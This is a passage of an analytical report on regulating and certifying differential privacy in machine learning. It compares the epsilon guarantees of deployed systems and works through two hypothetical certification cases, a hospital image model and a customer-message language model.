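In 2023, Ponomareva and colleagues suggested three informal tiers for machine learning: strong protection for an epsilon of at most 1, reasonable protection for an epsilon of at most 10, and weak or no formal protection for anything higher. One of the 12 experts used almost the same boundaries. The tiers summarised what researchers could achieve at the time and were not derived from a level of harm. Within the middle tier, the odds factor ranges from about 3 to about 22,000.

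Deployed systems do not fit neatly into these tiers because their units differ:

| System | Published guarantee | Unit | Does it cover everything one person contributed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,024-token sequence | No |
| Microsoft device data | ε = 4 | User, over six months | Only for those six months |
| Gboard, best English model in the new system | ρ = 0.215 (ε of about 4.1 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰) | Device | Yes, for people with one device |
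| SwiftKey | ε = 14, δ = 10⁻⁸ | User, as claimed | Doubtful for the heaviest users |
| 2020 US Census | ε = 19.61, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Person and housing unit | Yes, but exact published totals are outside the guarantee |

VaultGemma has the lowest epsilon but also the smallest privacy unit. The epsilon reported for the Census varies by source. Terada and colleagues start from 19.61, while Pilgram and colleagues give 18.19 for the final production setting. A registry would need to record the version, source and calculation behind each number.

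Some services publish new results indefinitely but limit each user's privacy loss only within a set period. LinkedIn, for example, has protected each user's contributions month by month in a service for advertisers. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* points out that this practice puts no hard limit on a user's total privacy loss over time.

### One limit for all data

A single limit would be simple to enforce because a hospital and a software company would face the same rule, and neither could ask to be placed in a more lenient category. The mathematics also supports a common rule to some extent, since the privacy guarantee does not depend on the kind of data. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes this guarantee as a worst-case guarantee against all possible attacks.

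The main difficulty is choosing the epsilon limit. A limit strict enough for a yes/no diagnosis would make many models useless. Ziller and colleagues' liver model lost most of its ability to outline tumours even at epsilon 8. If the law does not require DP, a hospital that cannot meet the limit may train without noise, which leaves patients worse off. A lenient limit avoids this but lets developers advertise weak protection as certified.

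Supporters of a strict limit can reply that some models should not be released. This argument is persuasive for models that anyone can download, but less so for a model that helps doctors inside one hospital, where other controls also protect the data. A single limit also has to specify the unit of privacy, because otherwise a developer can meet it by protecting smaller pieces of data.

### Limits that depend on the harm

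A regulator could instead decide how much an attacker may learn about a particular secret, and work backwards to epsilon. Under the replacement rule with a delta of zero, the largest permitted epsilon is the logarithm of the final odds divided by the starting odds:

| Secret | Starting belief | Highest acceptable belief | Largest epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no diagnosis | 50% | 75% | 1.1 |
| Disease that affects one person in 100 | 1% | 10% | 2.4 |
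| Random six-digit code | One in a million | One in 1,000 | 6.9 |

The acceptable beliefs in this table are examples. They let people argue about consequences they can understand instead of about epsilon. European drinking-water law works in a similar way. It sets limits for individual substances and requires laboratories to use methods that can measure concentrations as low as 30% of each limit.

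The approach works less well if the categories are "text", "images" and "tables". A collection of emails may contain diagnoses, addresses and access codes, so the most easily guessed secret determines the limit. The regulator would often set the same strict limit for mixed data as for a medical table. Basing categories on harm avoids labelling all text as low-risk, but someone still has to list the harms, estimate what attackers already know and update both.

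These limits hold as long as the secret appears in no more records than the guarantee covers, even though Hu and colleagues found that leakage varied at the same epsilon.

### Disclosure without a limit

The case for disclosure without a limit on epsilon is that nobody has shown which epsilon is right, and a limit set too early could entrench a mistake. Disclosure also lets researchers find errors. For example, Terada and colleagues could reassess the Census figure only because the Bureau had published its parameters. Disclosure has the most expert support, and developers could start disclosing immediately.

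However, disclosure can expose poor protection without obliging anyone to improve it. The people in the training data are often not the people choosing the product. A patient cannot avoid a hospital's model by reading its label, and a blogger may never learn that a company used their blog. Some buyers will also choose the most accurate model whatever its epsilon.

These arguments favour requiring disclosure from every developer who claims DP, and adding limits where a regulator can identify the harm. Any claim about people should use a person as the unit. A developer could still publish a guarantee for sequences or devices, but would have to say that is what it covers. This approach takes more work than setting a single epsilon limit, but it avoids declaring an epsilon of 2 safe for every purpose.

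### How to handle uncertain evidence

Certifiers should decide how to treat uncertain evidence before they see a file. Brännvall and colleagues describe an example from banking, where supervisors count how many times in 250 observations a bank's losses exceed what its risk model predicted. No single cutoff would reliably separate good models from bad ones, so the supervisors use three zones. In the middle zone, they ask for more information before acting.

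A DP certifier could do the same. If an audit proves that epsilon is larger than the developer claims, the certifier can reject the claim. If the code, logs and accounting together establish an upper bound on epsilon below the limit, the certifier can accept it. In all other cases, the certifier needs more evidence. For example, passing an audit is not enough without training logs, because an audit gives only a lower bound on epsilon.

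The two hypothetical files below claim the same epsilon, and the certifier applies the same limit to both. If an attacker could guess a person's secret correctly at best 1% of the time without the model, the attacker must not be able to guess it correctly more than 10% of the time with the model.

### A hospital image model with an epsilon of 2

A hospital trained a model on the scans of 12,000 patients. It claims an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 10⁻⁶ for each patient, where neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one patient. These values alone limit the attacker's success to 7.4%, so the model meets the standard if the claim is true.

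The certifier finds the following:

- **Accounting.** An independent accountant reproduces the epsilon. It also gives a trade-off curve with a mu of about 0.45, which lowers the limit on the attacker's success from 7.4% to 3.0%.
- **Unit.** The program combines all of a patient's gradients before clipping them, but it identifies patients by number, and 150 patients have two numbers.
- **Training run.** The logs match the configuration, and the hospital calculated nothing from the patients' scans before training.
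- **Tuning.** The hospital chose its settings on a public collection of scans.
- **Audit.** An audit with inserted gradients gives a lower bound of 1.1. On a test copy with half the noise, the same audit gives 3.1, which shows that it can detect a serious error.

The duplicate numbers make the claim false for 150 patients. Their mu could be 0.90, twice as high, which raises the limit on the attacker's success to 7.7%. This is still below 10%, but the epsilon of 2 does not apply to them. The hospital could merge the numbers and train again, but this would use everyone's data a second time. The certifier can instead approve the model and describe the exception.

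The check on tuning could easily have changed the verdict. If the hospital had made ten similar training runs on the patients' scans before the final one, counting all 11 would have raised mu to about 1.5 and epsilon to about 7.8. The attacker's limit would then have been 20%, so the certifier could not have approved the whole process on this evidence.

The certifier could defend this wording:

> Training limited the influence of each patient's scans to an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 10⁻⁶, under the add/remove rule. The protection is weaker for 150 patients with duplicate numbers. An attacker who could guess a patient's condition 1% of the time without this model could do so at most 3% of the time with it, or 8% for those 150 patients. The guarantee does not cover the public scans.

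The certificate should also cover secrets that are easier to guess. If an attacker could guess a condition correctly half the time without the model, the curve allows a success rate of up to 67% with it. A hospital that worries about such conditions needs a stricter standard than the one this model passed.

### A text model with an epsilon of 2

A company fine-tuned a public language model on messages from 200,000 customers. It cut the messages into two million sequences of 512 tokens, an average of ten per customer. The company claims an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 10⁻⁹ for each sequence, with blanking as the neighbour rule. The accounting, code and logs are correct.

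For a customer with one sequence, the limit on the attacker's success is 7.4%, which meets the standard. With two sequences, the general group formula gives an epsilon of 4 and a limit of 55%. With 12 or more sequences, the group delta exceeds 1 and the formula gives no guarantee.

The company could object that this formula is too pessimistic. Suppose its accountant shows a nearly Gaussian curve, with a mu of 0.35 per sequence. The limit for two sequences falls to about 5%, which meets the standard. But a customer with ten sequences has a mu of up to 3.5, and the limit is 88%. The average customer therefore lacks the required protection even under the more favourable calculation.

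The company also submits an extraction test, in which it tried to recover the secrets of 1,000 randomly chosen customers and failed for all of them. At 95% confidence, the attack's success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 600 of the 200,000 customers. Another attack might expose more. The test is useful evidence, but it cannot replace a guarantee for each customer.

The certifier should approve the claim about sequences and reject any claim that the model meets the standard for customers. This wording would be accurate:

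Training limited the influence of each 512-token sequence to an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 10⁻⁹ under the zero-out rule. Customers with several sequences have weaker protection, and this certificate does not show that the model meets the standard for them. The guarantee does not cover the text used to train the original public model.

The company could fix the problem by keeping at most two sequences per customer and recalculating the guarantee, or by combining each customer's gradients before clipping. Either change would require retraining the model and would probably make it less accurate. Even then, the guarantee would not fully protect people mentioned in several customers' messages.

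Neither certificate should call its model "anonymous", "GDPR-compliant" or "impossible to re-identify". The hospital's file is much better evidence for the European test because its unit is close to a whole person. But the authority would still have to judge whether the remaining risk is insignificant for each patient, including the 150 with duplicate numbers.

Each certificate should also name the dataset and require a new assessment whenever the developer reuses that dataset. Suppose the hospital releases more models trained on the same patients, each with the same guarantee. For patients with one number, five models together have a mu of about 1.0, which keeps the attacker's success below 10%. A sixth raises the upper limit on the attacker's success to 11%, so the collection would fail even though each model would pass on its own.
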